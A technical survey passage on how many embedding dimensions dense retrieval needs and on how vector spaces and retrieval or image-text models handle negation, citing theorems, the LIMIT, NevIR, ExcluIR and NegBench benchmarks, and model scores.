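*Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity* (2026) explains this result geometrically. If each document is a corner of a solid, a query vector can return any two documents whose corners are joined by an edge. In three dimensions, no solid with five or more corners has an edge between every pair. In four dimensions, some solids do, with any number of corners. Wang, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *R^{2k} is Theoretically Large Enough for Embedding-based Top-k Retrieval*, use such solids to show that 2k dimensions are enough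 to return any k documents when ranking by dot product or Euclidean distance, and 2k + 1 when ranking by cosine similarity. In principle, vectors with five dimensions can therefore return any two out of a billion documents.

In the first version of their paper, Weller and colleagues based their argument on sign-rank. In the current version, they acknowledge the 1985 result and note that the construction needs unlimited numerical precision. Bangachev and colleagues quantify the precision required. For pairs from a million documents, their analysis guarantees only that each score is at least 4 × 10⁻²⁶ from the threshold, whereas ordinary 32-bit floating-point numbers have about seven significant digits.

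The result also has little bearing on large answer sets. Reversing a query vector reverses the sign of every score, so returning everything except k documents takes no more dimensions than returning the k documents. Sets of intermediate size are harder to return. Wang and colleagues' analysis implies that a space needs only one dimension fewer than the number of documents for dot products to return every subset of a collection, including subsets of half its documents, which means 999,999 dimensions for a million documents.

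### Requiring a margin

Real encoders make small errors, so relevant documents should win by a clear amount. For Weller and colleagues, a query vector returns a set with margin γ if every document in the set outscores every other document by at least 2γ, with all vectors of length one. Their current theorem gives a minimum number of dimensions d for returning every set of k out of n documents:

d ≥ log C(n, k) / log(1 + 1/γ)

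Here C(n, k) is the number of such sets. The proof counts how many query vectors fit into the space:

1. Take two different sets A and B with query vectors a and b. Some document v is in A but not B, and some document w is in B but not A.
2. By the margin, a · (v − w) ≥ 2γ and b · (w − v) ≥ 2γ. Adding these gives (a − b) · (v − w) ≥ 4γ.
3. Two vectors of length one are at most 2 apart, so v − w has a length of at most 2. The distance between a and b must therefore be at least 2γ.
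4. Balls of radius γ around all the query vectors thus don't overlap, and they all lie inside one ball of radius 1 + γ. Volume in d dimensions grows with the d-th power of the radius, so there is room for at most ((1 + γ)/γ)ᵈ of them, which is (1 + 1/γ)ᵈ.

For a margin of 0.1, which Weller and colleagues consider roughly standard in practice, the minimum numbers of dimensions are:

| Documents | Sets of 2 | Sets of 10 | Sets of 100 | Sets of 1,000 |
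|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten thousand | 8 | 33 | 233 | 1,354 |
| A million | 12 | 52 | 425 | 3,296 |
| A billion | 17 | 81 | 713 | 6,177 |

They argue that the larger figures already exceed what web-scale search engines use, which is mostly under 1,000 dimensions. However, for sets of 100 or 1,000, no number of dimensions can provide a margin of 0.1. If all the documents are at right angles to one another, a query vector equally similar to k of them has a cosine of 1/√k with each and 0 with the rest. For k = 100 the gap is 0.1, but the margin requires 0.2. Wang and colleagues prove that, for n documents, no arrangement can have a gap larger than n/√(k(n − 1)(n − k)), which is close to 1/√k in large collections. A margin of 0.1 is therefore impossible for sets of more than about 25 documents. The figures of 425 and 1,354 are valid lower bounds, but for a task that no vector space can perform,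 so they don't show that 768 dimensions are too few for a realistic task.

Bangachev and colleagues instead ask how many dimensions are needed to get close to the best possible margin, which is about 1/(2√k). They prove that on the order of k log(n/k) dimensions are necessary and sufficient. To prove sufficiency, they take vectors that achieve the best margin in a high-dimensional space and project them into a smaller one. A query vector with margin m exists exactly when every weighted average of the relevant documents' vectors and the reversed vectors of the irrelevant documents has length at least m. A suitable projection nearly preserves the lengths of these averages, so the smaller space also contains a query vector with almost the same margin.

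For sets of 100 documents, k log(n/k) is about 920 in a collection of a million and 1,610 in a collection of a billion. It less than doubles when the collection grows a thousandfold, which helps explain why embeddings with about a thousand dimensions work on huge collections. But the theorem doesn't specify the constant factor, so it can't be used to determine whether 768 or 4,096 dimensions are enough for a particular k.

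*What Limits Does Quantization Place on Dense Top-k Retrieval?* examines a separate minimum on vector size, which comes from limited precision. Each answer set needs a different query vector, and a vector stored in b bits has at most 2ᵇ possible values. A system that can return any set of 100 documents from a million therefore needs query vectors of at least 1,469 bits, or 46 coordinates of 32 bits each.

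### Vectors trained without an encoder

Weller and colleagues also looked for the capacity limit experimentally. They gave each document and query its own vector, without using text or an encoder, and trained these "free embeddings" directly on the test answers, with one query for every pair of documents. For each number of dimensions, they added documents until training could no longer get every query right. This happened at 14 documents with 5 dimensions, 36 with 10, 120 with 20 and 626 with 45, the largest number of dimensions tested.

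A cubic curve fits these points closely. Extrapolating it to the sizes of real embeddings gives limits of about 500,000 documents at 512 dimensions, 4 million at 1,024 and 250 million at 4,096. A real encoder can't outperform vectors trained on the test itself, so Weller and colleagues conclude that even the largest embeddings can't represent every pair of documents in a web-scale collection.

But the sign-rank proof shows that suitable vectors exist in five dimensions for any number of documents, so the breakdown at 14 documents happened because training failed to find them. Bangachev and colleagues repeated the experiment with up to 240 documents and two losses. One was InfoNCE, the contrastive loss Weller and colleagues had used, which compares a match with all the other candidates. The other was the sigmoid loss from SigLIP, which treats each query-document pair as a separate yes-or-no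 question. The number of dimensions needed rose with the number of documents under InfoNCE, as in the original experiment, but stayed close to five under the sigmoid loss.

Their explanation is that InfoNCE makes the relevant documents compete with each other. If two relevant documents score 0.8 and 0.6 and everything else scores far lower, the ranking is perfect. But at a temperature of 0.07, the two documents' combined loss is about 2.97, compared with 1.39 if their scores were equal, so training pushes their scores together even though the ranking doesn't require it.

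This explanation may not apply to the original experiment. The formula in Weller and colleagues' paper sums over the relevant documents inside the logarithm, so they no longer compete with each other, but the loss can be low even when the ranking is wrong. For example, if the relevant documents score 0.8 and 0.1 and an irrelevant one scores 0.2, the loss is only about 0.0002. In both versions, minimizing the loss is a different goal from ranking the documents correctly.

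Wang and colleagues found a further sign that training was the obstacle when they trained only the document vectors and set each query vector to the average of its answers' vectors. This leaves far fewer numbers to adjust, which should make a solution harder to find, but the number of dimensions needed still grew at most logarithmically with the number of documents. The extrapolation to 250 million documents is thus a forecast for one training method, extended from 45 dimensions to 4,096.

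### The LIMIT dataset

To test real models, Weller and colleagues turned the problem into a plain-English dataset called LIMIT. It contains 50,000 short documents, each of which names an invented person and lists fewer than 50 things that person likes. Each of the 1,000 queries has the form "who likes apples?" and exactly two correct answers. All the answers come from a group of 46 people, who form 1,035 pairs, so nearly every pair is the answer to some query. A small version of the dataset contains only those 46 documents. The queries contain no "and" or "or", so a model can fail without having misunderstood a logical word.

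The table shows the percentage of correct answers that each system found within its first 100 results on the full dataset, and within its first 2 and 20 results on the small one.

| System | Dimensions | Full, first 100 | Small, first 2 | Small, first 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promptriever | 4,096 | 18.9 | 54.3 | 97.7 |
| GritLM | 4,096 | 12.9 | 38.4 | 90.5 |
| Gemini Embeddings | 3,072 | 10.0 | 33.7 | 87.9 |
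| E5-Mistral | 4,096 | 8.3 | 29.5 | 85.2 |
| Qwen3 Embedding | 4,096 | 4.8 | 19.0 | 73.8 |
| Snowflake Arctic | 1,024 | 3.3 | 19.4 | 76.0 |
| GTE-ModernColBERT (many vectors per text) | – | 54.8 | 83.5 | 99.1 |
| BM25 (keywords) | – | 93.6 | 97.8 | 100.0 |

On the small version, random guessing would find 4% of the relevant documents in the first two results and 43% in the first 20. The task is easy for a system that reads queries and documents together. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a large language model, answered all 1,000 queries correctly when given them and the 46 documents in a single prompt.

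BM25 does well partly because the queries and documents use the same words. When Weller and colleagues replaced the items in the small collection with synonyms, such as "spectacles" for "glasses", BM25's score fell by more than 89% and Qwen3's by 38.9%. BM25 then did worse than most of the single-vector models.

### Why models fail on LIMIT

A shortage of dimensions can't explain these results. Each query has two correct answers, so five dimensions are enough in principle, and the free embeddings solved the 46-document version with 12. Weller and colleagues acknowledge that the models' failure on that version suggests other weaknesses. Their fine-tuning experiment supports this. When they trained an encoder with 32-dimensional output on the test queries themselves, it ranked 85.5% of the correct answers in the first two places. The resulting vectors were useless for new queries, but 32 dimensions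 were enough to represent most of the answers.

Scores rise with the number of dimensions. On the full dataset, Promptriever found 0.1% of the answers in its first 100 results with 32 dimensions and 18.9% with 4,096. But the researchers made the shorter vectors by truncating the longer ones, which harms models that were not trained for it. Scores also differ widely between models whose vectors are equally long. Qwen3 scored about a quarter as high as Promptriever. The number of dimensions may still matter for other reasons. *Scaling Laws for Embedding Dimension in Information Retrieval* (2026) reports curves that accurately predict retrieval performance from the number of dimensions and model size.

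The most direct reply is *On Strengths and Limitations of Single-Vector Embeddings* (Archish S, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026). It also points out that 2k + 1 dimensions are enough, and attributes much of the failure to two other causes. LIMIT's texts differ from the models' training data, and the similarity the models learned is not the kind of relevance LIMIT tests. For example, a list that includes apples among dozens of other likes is only slightly "about" apples. In the paper's experiments, fine-tuning substantially raised the scores of single-vector models, though multi-vector models stayed well ahead. Fine-tuning also reduced the single-vector models' performance on MS MARCO, a standard search benchmark, by more than 40%.

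This conflicts with Weller and colleagues' own result. They trained an encoder on about 2,000 similar examples with different items, and its first ten results still contained at most 2.8% of the answers. They took this as evidence that unfamiliar text was not the problem. But the experiment used one model and five passes over a small training set, so it can't rule out that better training would help.

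*The Limits of Binding in Dual Encoders* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about image-text models that confuse "red car, black ball" with "black car, red ball". It reports that an image can be more similar to each object it contains than to any other object, as long as the number of objects in the image is at most half the number of dimensions. With 512 dimensions, that allows up to 256 objects, far more than the two with which these models already make mistakes.

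### Queries with many answers

The reassuring results all assume small answer sets. *Retrieval Needs Multivectors* (Agarwal, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) examines queries that join several "or" conditions with "and", such as "red or blue, and cotton or linen". It proves that for one family of such queries, the number of dimensions a single vector needs grows exponentially with the number of conditions, even when no margin is required between the scores of relevant and irrelevant documents. If each text has several vectors, the total size needed grows only polynomially.

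This is consistent with the 2k + 1 result because k is enormous here. The collection in the proof contains a document for every combination of values for a list of yes-or-no attributes. In the smallest case covered, with two conditions, the list has about 772 million attributes, and the number of documents is 2 to that power. No real shop has a catalogue that large, so the theorem is about how the requirement grows.

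Agarwal and colleagues also built ANDOR, a benchmark of queries of this kind over 50,000 invented products. Multi-vector models scored 2 to 10 times as high as single-vector ones before fine-tuning, and about twice as high afterwards. The gap remained even for Jina v4, which produces both kinds of representation and was fine-tuned on both together, so differences in training are a less likely explanation here than for LIMIT. But the proof doesn't apply to a catalogue of 50,000 products, so suitable single vectors may exist that training fails to find.

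Questions about knowledge graphs, the networks of facts that Hamilton and colleagues queried, often have many correct answers too. A model that predicts missing facts usually scores each candidate answer by a dot product, so the same limits apply. Badreddine, van Krieken and Serafini calculate how many dimensions are certain to be enough for several graphs in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-based Link Prediction* (2026). In a biomedical graph of 93,773 items, one question has 29,328 correct answers, so the 2k + 1 rule gives 58,657 dimensions. Placing items that answer the same questions next to each other reduces the number of sign changes, which lowers the figure to 6,051. The models in their main experiments had at most 1,000 dimensions, although the true minimum could be lower than either figure. Replacing the single set of scores with a mixture of four raised one such model's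 ranking score from 0.801 to 0.837, where 1 means the correct answer always comes first. More than half of that gain came from the extra network layers, since the same layers without a mixture reached 0.821.

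## What negation demands of a vector

Reversing a query vector reverses its ranking, so if a query ranks photographs of dogs first, its reverse ranks them last. For some purposes, this is an easy way to express "not a dog". But "not" has several uses in English, and a vector that works well for one may work badly for another.

### Four kinds of opposition

| Kind | Example | What satisfies it |
|---|---|---|
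| Logical negation | "not a dog" | Anything else at all, from a wolf to a screwdriver |
| Antonym | "cold", the opposite of "hot" | Only things at the other end of the scale (lukewarm water is neither) |
| Exclusion | "a hotel but not one with a pool" | Only hotels, and only some of them |
| Everyday denial | "This is not a dog", in conversation | Probably something that one could mistake for a dog |

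*There Is No Logical Negation Here, But There Are Alternatives* (Kruszewski, Paperno and colleagues, 2017) contrasts "This is not a dog, it is a wolf" with "This is not a dog, it is a screwdriver". The two are equally good as logic, since neither a wolf nor a screwdriver is a dog, but only the first sounds natural. The same sentence with "tarantula" falls somewhere in between. The psychologist Peter Wason proposed that people usually deny what somebody might have believed, which makes "the whale is not a fish" easier to interpret than "the whale is not a motorcycle". Later experiments supported this.

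Context and emphasis can change the alternatives. In an eye test with pictures of boys and submarines, "this is not a boy" means it is a submarine. "Johnny didn't travel to Manchester by train" suggests a different traveller, destination or vehicle, depending on which word the speaker stresses. Written text usually doesn't mark the stress, so an encoder has to give all three readings the same vector.

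### Why "hot" is close to "cold"

Embeddings learned from context have trouble separating opposites because opposites occur in similar contexts. Suppose that "hot" occurs 40 times near "water", 30 times near "weather", 15 times near "stove" and twice near "ice", and that the counts for "cold" are 35, 35, 2 and 12. The cosine of the two count vectors is 0.94. The counts for "stove" and "ice" differ, but the larger, similar counts for "water" and "weather" outweigh them. Negation with "not" or "no" causes the same problem, since "a dog was barking" and "no dog was barking" have nearly the same words around "dog".

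Kruszewski and colleagues cite a 2013 survey by Mohammad and others, which proposed that strongly contrasting words share contexts more often than other word pairs do. Ordinary similarity scores therefore can't separate antonyms from synonyms, so researchers turned to dictionaries. An early method, retrofitting, pulled the vectors of related words together. Counter-fitting, which Mrkšić and colleagues introduced in 2016, added lists of antonyms. It adjusts finished word vectors by pushing antonyms apart until their cosine is no higher than 0, pulling synonyms together, and trying to keep other close neighbours about as close as they were.

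This corrects the similarity scores of listed words, but it doesn't provide a vector for "not hot". In 2017, Rimell and colleagues used antonyms as the negations of adjectives, training a network to produce the antonym of a given word. But replacing "not hot" with "cold" would be wrong for lukewarm water, which is neither, and most nouns have no antonym.

### Three demands on "not a dog"

A single vector for "not a dog" has to satisfy demands that pull in different directions:

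1. It should be far from "dog", because the two contradict each other.
2. It should be near "dog", because both are about dogs.
3. It should be near "cat", "chair" and almost everything else, because it is true of them.

One cosine can't meet the first two demands at once, and geometry limits how well it can meet the third. Kang and colleagues note that, strictly speaking, "not a dog" correctly describes every image without a dog, so its cosine with all of them should be near 1. If its cosine is at least 0.9 with both a photograph of a cat and one of a chair, the text is within 26 degrees of each, so the photographs are within 52 degrees of each other and have a cosine of at least 0.62. Every pair of photographs without a dog would have to be at least that similar. If the photographs were instead at right angles to each other, a text equally similar to 1,000 of them would have a cosine of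 at most about 0.03 with each.

Choosing the right caption requires much less. For example, a photograph of a dog could lie at 0 degrees, one without a dog at 90 degrees, the caption "a dog" at 40 degrees and the caption "not a dog" at 50 degrees. The dog photograph then has a cosine of 0.77 with "a dog" and 0.64 with "not a dog", and the scores are swapped for the other photograph. Both photographs get the right caption, although the two captions have a cosine of 0.98 with each other. A high similarity between a statement and its negation is therefore not an error in itself, but it leaves small gaps between the scores, which encoder errors can easily reverse.

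### The negation condition for an ideal CLIP

Kang and colleagues start from the opposite premise. Their fourth condition for an ideal CLIP has three parts:

- The text "chair" is less similar to "not a chair" than any other text is.
- An image of a chair is less similar to "not a chair" than to any other text.
- "Not a chair" and "not a penguin" are more similar to each other than "chair" and "penguin" are.

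The third part is there because negated concepts overlap. Given M mutually exclusive concepts, including "chair" and "penguin", "not a chair" and "not a penguin" are both true of M − 2 of them, while "chair" and "penguin" are never true of the same one.

The proof that no space can meet this condition places the concepts in a regular simplex, with a cosine of −1/(M − 1) between each pair. It then looks for the unit vector n that is as similar as possible to all the other concepts and as dissimilar as possible to "chair". With c for the "chair" vector and S, as before, for the sum of all the concept vectors, this means maximising

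n · (S − 2c)

Since S is zero for a simplex, the best n is −c, the reversed vector of "chair". Likewise, the best vector for "not a penguin" is −p. But (−c) · (−p) = c · p, so the two negations are exactly as similar to each other as "chair" and "penguin" are, which violates the third part. Kang and colleagues add that "not a chair" is also more similar to "penguin" than to "not a penguin".

Like their superposition lemma, this proof replaces a set of inequalities with a maximisation that the inequalities don't require. A world with only a chair, a penguin and a car is enough for a counterexample. The vectors for the three concepts lie 120 degrees apart in a plane, and their third coordinate is 0. The vector for each negated text is −0.6 times the vector of the concept it negates, plus 0.8 on the third coordinate. The table compares the resulting cosines with those of reversed vectors and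 of the true sets, written as 0s and 1s.

| Pair | True sets | Reversed vectors | Reversed, with shared coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Chair", "not a chair" | 0 | −1 | −0.6 |
| "Chair", "penguin" | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| "Penguin", "not a chair" | 0.71 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| "Not a chair", "not a penguin" | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.46 |

The last column meets all three parts of the condition. It also meets the condition on basic concepts if each image has the same vector as its label, small shifts represent attributes, and the vector for an image of two objects lies midway between the objects' vectors. The construction works for any larger number of concepts and needs M dimensions, which the proof's assumptions allow. The proof therefore rules out reversal as a way of meeting the condition, but not every other way. The construction barely improves search results, though, because images have a 0 on the shared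 coordinate, so "not a chair" ranks them exactly as the reversed vector does.

The column for the true sets shows a problem with the premise. An image of a chair has a cosine of 0 with both "not a chair" and "penguin", so even a perfect record of what is true fails the second part of the condition. Both texts are false of the image, and there is no logical reason to rank one below the other. The first part has the same problem if it covers all texts, because "a wooden chair" contradicts "not a chair" just as "a chair" does. Requiring a statement and its negation to be the least similar pair is an extra assumption, and it conflicts with the second demand, that the two stay close because they share a topic.

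### Reversal as an antonym

Reversing a vector can express logical negation exactly, provided that the threshold for a match changes sign too. Suppose that a photograph counts as showing a dog if its cosine with "dog" is at least 0.3. The photographs that fail this test are exactly those whose cosine with the reversed vector is above −0.3. Reversal also works in the model from Schockaert's proofs about conjunction, where σ(a · e) is the probability that a thing e has an attribute a. Since σ(−a · e) = 1 − σ(a · e), the reversed vector gives the probability that the thing lacks the attribute.

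If a search system represents "not a dog" by reversing the vector for "dog" and uses the same threshold of 0.3 for every query, "not a dog" accepts only photographs whose cosine with "dog" is −0.3 or lower. Anything between −0.3 and 0.3 counts as neither. Antonyms such as "hot" and "cold" leave a similar gap, since lukewarm water is neither. Unrelated vectors in many dimensions are nearly at right angles, so the gap could contain most of the collection. Reversal is also unsuitable for everyday denial, because it ranks the things least like a dog first and wolves near the bottom.

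### Projecting one meaning out of another

For exclusion, a system can start from the vector for A and remove B. Plain subtraction, A − B, is the simplest way. Widdows (2003), in *Orthogonal Negation in Vector Spaces for Modelling Word-Meanings and Document Retrieval*, proposed projection instead, an operation taken from quantum logic. It subtracts just enough of B to leave a vector at right angles to it:

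A NOT B = A − (A · B / B · B) B

The paper's example is "web NOT internet", a query from someone interested in spiders. In two dimensions, let "internet" be (1, 0) and "web" be (0.8, 0.6). Their dot product is 0.8, so projection gives (0.8, 0.6) − 0.8 × (1, 0) = (0, 0.6). Subtracting "internet" from "web" gives (−0.2, 0.6). The table shows the cosine of each query with three pages.

| Page | "web" | Subtraction | Projection |
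|---|---|---|---|
| Spiders (0, 1) | 0.60 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| The internet (1, 0) | 0.80 | −0.32 | 0 |
| Both (0.71, 0.71) | 0.99 | 0.45 | 0.71 |

Subtraction pushes the mixed page further down, but by an arbitrary amount that depends on the length of B. It also changes the query when there is nothing to remove. "Spider" at (0, 1) minus "internet" becomes (−1, 1), whose cosine with the spider page is only 0.71. Projection leaves "spider" where it was, and applying projection twice gives the same result as applying it once.

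A Boolean search for "web NOT internet" removes pages that contain the word "internet" but keeps those that contain "online" instead. Projection lowers the scores of both kinds of page, because the two words have similar vectors. Widdows reports that projection returned up to 76% fewer synonyms and neighbours of the unwanted term than Boolean methods did.

However, projection doesn't guarantee exclusion. Once the query has a cosine of 0 with "internet", internet content no longer helps a page, but it doesn't disqualify the page either. The mixed page scores 0.71, so it outranks a page that has nothing to do with the internet but scores only 0.5 for spiders. As with adding vectors for "and", a page can make up for failing one part of the query by scoring high on the other.

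Projection also can't express "not B" alone, because it needs an A to start from, as Hermann, Grefenstette and Blunsom (2013) point out in *"Not not bad" is not "bad"*. Kruszewski and colleagues object that a right angle is too strict a description of meaning, because an Italian who is not Roman still has much in common with Romans, such as speaking Italian. Suppose the coordinates stand for speaking Italian, living in Rome and living in Milan. A Roman at (1, 1, 0) and a Milanese at (1, 0, 1) then have a cosine of 0.5, but "Italian NOT Roman" has a cosine of 0 with the Roman. This matters less for a search engine, as long as the Milanese ranks first.

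### Keeping the domain and reversing the value

Hermann and colleagues divide a word's representation into three parts so that "not blue" remains a colour. The domain records the kind of thing the word is about, such as colour. The value distinguishes the word from others in its domain, as blue differs from red. The function is a matrix that represents the word's effect on the words it combines with. Negation leaves the domain and function unchanged and multiplies some of the value coordinates by −μ, where μ is between 0 and 1.

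Reversing only the value resolves the conflict between the first two demands by giving each its own coordinates. If "hot" has a domain of 1 and a value of 1, and μ is 0.5, then "not hot" is (1, −0.5) and "cold" is (1, −1). "Not hot" then has a cosine similarity of 0.32 with "hot" and 0.95 with "cold". This suits adjectives on a scale, for which "not hot" often suggests something somewhat cold. It doesn't meet the third demand, since a screwdriver is outside the domain of temperature words.

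The factor μ accounts for the way negation weakens words. "Good" is more positive than "not bad". If "good" has a value of 1 and "bad" −1, then "not bad" has 0.5 and "not not bad" has −0.25, so a second "not" restores the direction but not the strength. In logic, "not not bad" would be exactly "bad", but that rule is about when a statement is true, while μ is about how strong it sounds.

Hermann and colleagues also show that a type of neural network popular at the time couldn't implement this negation. In a simplified version of it, each word a has a vector v(a) and a matrix M(a), and a two-word phrase gets

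v = M(a) v(b) + M(b) v(a)

M = M(a) + M(b)

For "not blue", the first line has to reverse part of the vector for "blue" without adding anything, so the vector for "not" must be zero and its matrix must be the one that multiplies the chosen value coordinates by −μ. But the second line has to leave the function of "blue" unchanged, which requires the matrix for "not" to be zero, so no matrix can satisfy both lines.

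They solve this by giving each word a weight that determines how much of its matrix passes on to the phrase. With a weight of zero, "not" acts on "blue" but passes on none of its own matrix, so a car that is not blue is still fully a car. The contradiction depends on using the same simple addition for every pair of words, so it doesn't apply to transformers, which can treat "not" differently in each sentence.

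The paper contains no experiments, and Kruszewski and colleagues doubt that anyone could learn suitable domain and value coordinates from text on a large scale. Their own study suggests that everyday denial of nouns needs almost no operation. They asked people how plausible various alternatives were after a denial such as "this is not a dog", and compared the ratings with the similarity between the word vectors of the denied noun and each alternative. Similarity alone predicted the ratings almost as well as they thought possible, and adding sentence context and training helped only slightly. For this kind of negation, it helps that "dog" and "wolf" have similar vectors because they occur in similar contexts. Kruszewski and colleagues suggest treating "not" as a function that takes the denied word and gives a probability for each possible alternative, which a single point doesn't provide.

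### Subtracting from everything

Lewis (2020), in *Towards Logical Negation in Compositional Distributional Semantics*, aims for the logical kind of negation and gives up points to get it. Each word becomes a matrix built from the vectors of its more specific terms, so "mammal" combines dogs, cats, whales and so on. After scaling each matrix so that its largest eigenvalue (the most it stretches any vector) is 1, negation subtracts it from the identity matrix I, which stands for everything:

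not w = I − w

In the simplest case, all the numbers off the diagonal are zero, and the diagonal works like the vectors of the toy world. If "dog" has the diagonal (1, 0, 0) and "mammal" (1, 1, 0), then "not a dog" has (0, 1, 1) and "not a mammal" has (0, 0, 1). One word entails another if subtracting its matrix from the other's leaves no negative eigenvalues. "Dog" entails "mammal" under this rule, and "not a mammal" entails "not a dog". This reversal always holds, because (I − dog) − (I − mammal) equals mammal − dog. Double negation also gives back the original matrix. But the matrices are much larger than vectors, so a 300-dimensional word vector becomes a matrix of 90,000 numbers.

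Lewis tested the method on pairs of short sentences in which the first entails the second, such as "summer finish" and "season end", together with the same pairs in reverse order. Further versions negated the noun, the verb or both. For example, if some non-mammals run, then some non-dogs move. These are the AUC scores for the better of two entailment measures:

| Method | No negation | Noun negated | Verb negated | Both negated |
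|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nouns only | 0.926 | 0.921 | 0.925 | 0.923 |
| Average of noun and verb | 0.947 | 0.946 | 0.948 | 0.946 |
| Coordinate-wise product | 0.960 | 0.874 | 0.931 | 0.950 |

The first two rows hardly change, but this is not evidence that the negation works, because the measure depends only on the difference between two matrices. Subtracting both from I and swapping them leaves that difference unchanged. Like Henderson and Popa's direction task, the test also requires only a judgment of which of two related items is more general. Lewis expects that adding unrelated pairs would lower the scores.

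The product is a better test because it combines the negated word with the rest of the sentence. It does best when the sentence has no negation, but when only the noun is negated, it scores below the method that ignores the verb. Two other ways of combining the matrices also score below that method, at 0.874 to 0.896. Lewis has no explanation for the drop.

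## How search and image-text models score on negation, and what retraining changes

A vector space that can represent negation is of little use if the encoder produces the same vector with or without the word "not". *NevIR* (Weller, Lawrie and Van Durme, 2023) gives a dangerous example of negation being missed. Google Search answered a question about seizures with advice to hold the person down and put something in their mouth, but the web page it drew on had listed these as things not to do.

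### Two paragraphs and two queries

The NevIR test, from the paper of the same name, has 2,556 items. Each contains two paragraphs that are nearly identical apart from a negation. In one item, both paragraphs say that stainless steel replaced nickel in coins, but only one makes an exception for the United States and Canada. For each paragraph, paid annotators wrote a query that it answers and the other doesn't. They could not use any word that appears in only one paragraph, so matching words is almost no help. A model gets credit for an item only if it ranks the right paragraph first for both queries.

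For a bi-encoder with document vectors d₁ and d₂ and query vectors q₁ and q₂, this means

q₁ · (d₁ − d₂) > 0 and q₂ · (d₁ − d₂) < 0

The two queries usually differ by only a few words, so a model that ignores negation gives them almost the same vector. It then ranks the same paragraph first both times, which is right for one query and wrong for the other. Because a pair counts only when both queries are right, the model scores close to 0%. Random guessing gets each query right half the time, and both right 1/2 × 1/2 = 25% of the time.

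A model can therefore score below 25% without preferring wrong answers. Vexler and colleagues report that BGE-Large, a widely used bi-encoder, ranked the right paragraph first for 61.1% of single queries but got both queries right in only 25.6% of items. These figures imply that it chose the same paragraph for both queries in about 71% of items.

### Scores on NevIR

The fullest set of results comes from van den Elsen, Barkhof and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducing NevIR*, who reran the original experiments and added newer models:

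| System | Type | Items fully correct |
|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF | Keyword matching | 2.0% |
| DPR | Bi-encoder | 6.5% |
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | Bi-encoder | 8.1% |
| multi-qa-mpnet-base-dot-v1 | Bi-encoder | 11.1% |
| gte-Qwen2-7B-instruct | Bi-encoder | 19.0% |
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-large | Bi-encoder | 22.6% |
| GritLM-7B | Bi-encoder | 39.0% |
| ColBERTv1 | Many vectors per text | 19.8% |
| MonoT5-3B | Cross-encoder | 50.6% |
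| jina-reranker-v2-base-multilingual | Cross-encoder | 65.2% |
| GPT-4o | Language model as re-ranker | 70.1% |
| o3-mini | Language model as re-ranker | 77.3% |

All the bi-encoders in the original study scored between 6.5% and 11.1%. Cross-encoders and re-rankers have the advantage of reading the query and the paragraph together.

Model size doesn't explain the differences within each type. GritLM and one version of Promptriever build on the same seven-billion-parameter model from Mistral, yet Promptriever scored 19.7%, about half GritLM's score. The Jina cross-encoder beat MonoT5-3B by 15 points with a tenth as many parameters. Van den Elsen and colleagues suspect that the Jina model's training included more or better examples of negation. Consistent with this, cross-encoders trained on entailment data generally did better in the original study than those trained on MS MARCO, which contains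 little negation.

It is unclear whether 100% is a realistic target on NevIR. Weller and colleagues gave ten items to three people, who got all of them right. But *Preference Is Not Position* (Bian, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports a human review of 76 NevIR queries, in which reviewers found neither paragraph clearly better for 19 and left four unresolved. In the 52 cases where they preferred one paragraph, they disagreed with the official answer five times. Some of o3-mini's remaining errors may therefore be faults in the test.

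The evidence on more recent embedding models is less direct. Bian and colleagues put NevIR's test paragraphs into a single collection of 2,081 and searched it with a mixture of methods. A Qwen3 embedding model contributed 70% of the score, and BM25 and a learned keyword model contributed 15% each. This mixture ranked the right paragraph higher for 52.3% of individual queries and for both queries in 10.8% of pairs.

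Re-ranking the first 20 results with a BGE cross-encoder raised the share of fully correct pairs to 43.4%. Re-ranking them with Qwen3-14B, a language model that graded each paragraph from 0 to 4, raised it to 59.0%, but the model gave both paragraphs the same grade for 27% of queries, usually the highest grade. These figures are not directly comparable with those in the table, because the right paragraph had to be retrieved from a collection and the mixture's weights came from a Chinese search system. They do suggest that a newer embedder doesn't solve the problem.

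*Coverage Under Contradiction* (2026) also tests recent models. It uses a language model to negate facts in documents, adds the altered documents to existing search collections, and measures how well the first 20 results still cover the facts a searcher needs. On one measure, BM25's score fell less than those of Qwen3-Embedding-8B and a recent Jina embedder on all six collections. On RAG 2024, for example, BM25 lost 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1, Qwen3 lost 0.27 and Jina lost 0.25. On a recall measure, however, the three lost about the same on that collection. BM25 doesn't interpret negation either, so its smaller losses must have some other cause.

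### Exclusion in the query

*ExcluIR* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) puts the negation in the query, whereas NevIR has it in the paragraphs. One of ExcluIR's 3,452 test queries asks for a film starring Paul Walker other than the Christmas drama "Noel". The right document is a biography of Walker, and the wrong one is about "Noel". ChatGPT wrote the queries from pairs of related documents, and 17 people checked and corrected them. A model gets credit for a query if it ranks the right document above the wrong one, so guessing scores 50%.

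BM25 scored 53.5%. Bi-encoders trained on HotpotQA, the question collection that supplied the documents, scored 54% to 57%. Those trained on Natural Questions, a collection with more varied queries, scored 59% to 68%. The best cross-encoder reached 70.9%, barely ahead of the bi-encoder all-mpnet-base-v2 at 69.0%.

That bi-encoder had scored only 8.1% on NevIR. Part of the difference comes from the scoring, since ExcluIR gives credit for single queries. ExcluIR's two documents are also about different things, so a model can tell them apart without noticing a negation inside either one.

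### Captions that say what is missing

*Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues, 2025) introduces NegBench, a collection of 79,000 examples for testing image-text models. In its multiple-choice task, a model chooses among four captions for an image, so guessing scores 25%. A caption may affirm something ("This image includes A"), deny something ("This image does not include B") or do both ("This image includes A but not B").

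CLIP chose correctly for 39.2% of images from COCO, the highest score among the five CLIP models in the main comparison. NegCLIP, whose training on shuffled captions had helped with word order, scored 28.6%. Larger versions of CLIP and the newer models SigLIP and AIMV2 did no better than CLIP.

Accuracy differs greatly between kinds of caption, which the average doesn't show. On another set of photographs, CLIP was right 82% of the time when the correct caption was an affirmation and 3% of the time when it was a denial. The second figure is far below chance because CLIP ignores "not". For a photograph that shows a dog and no cat, "This image does not include a cat" is true and "This image does not include a dog" is false. A model that responds only to the nouns picks the false caption because it mentions the dog.

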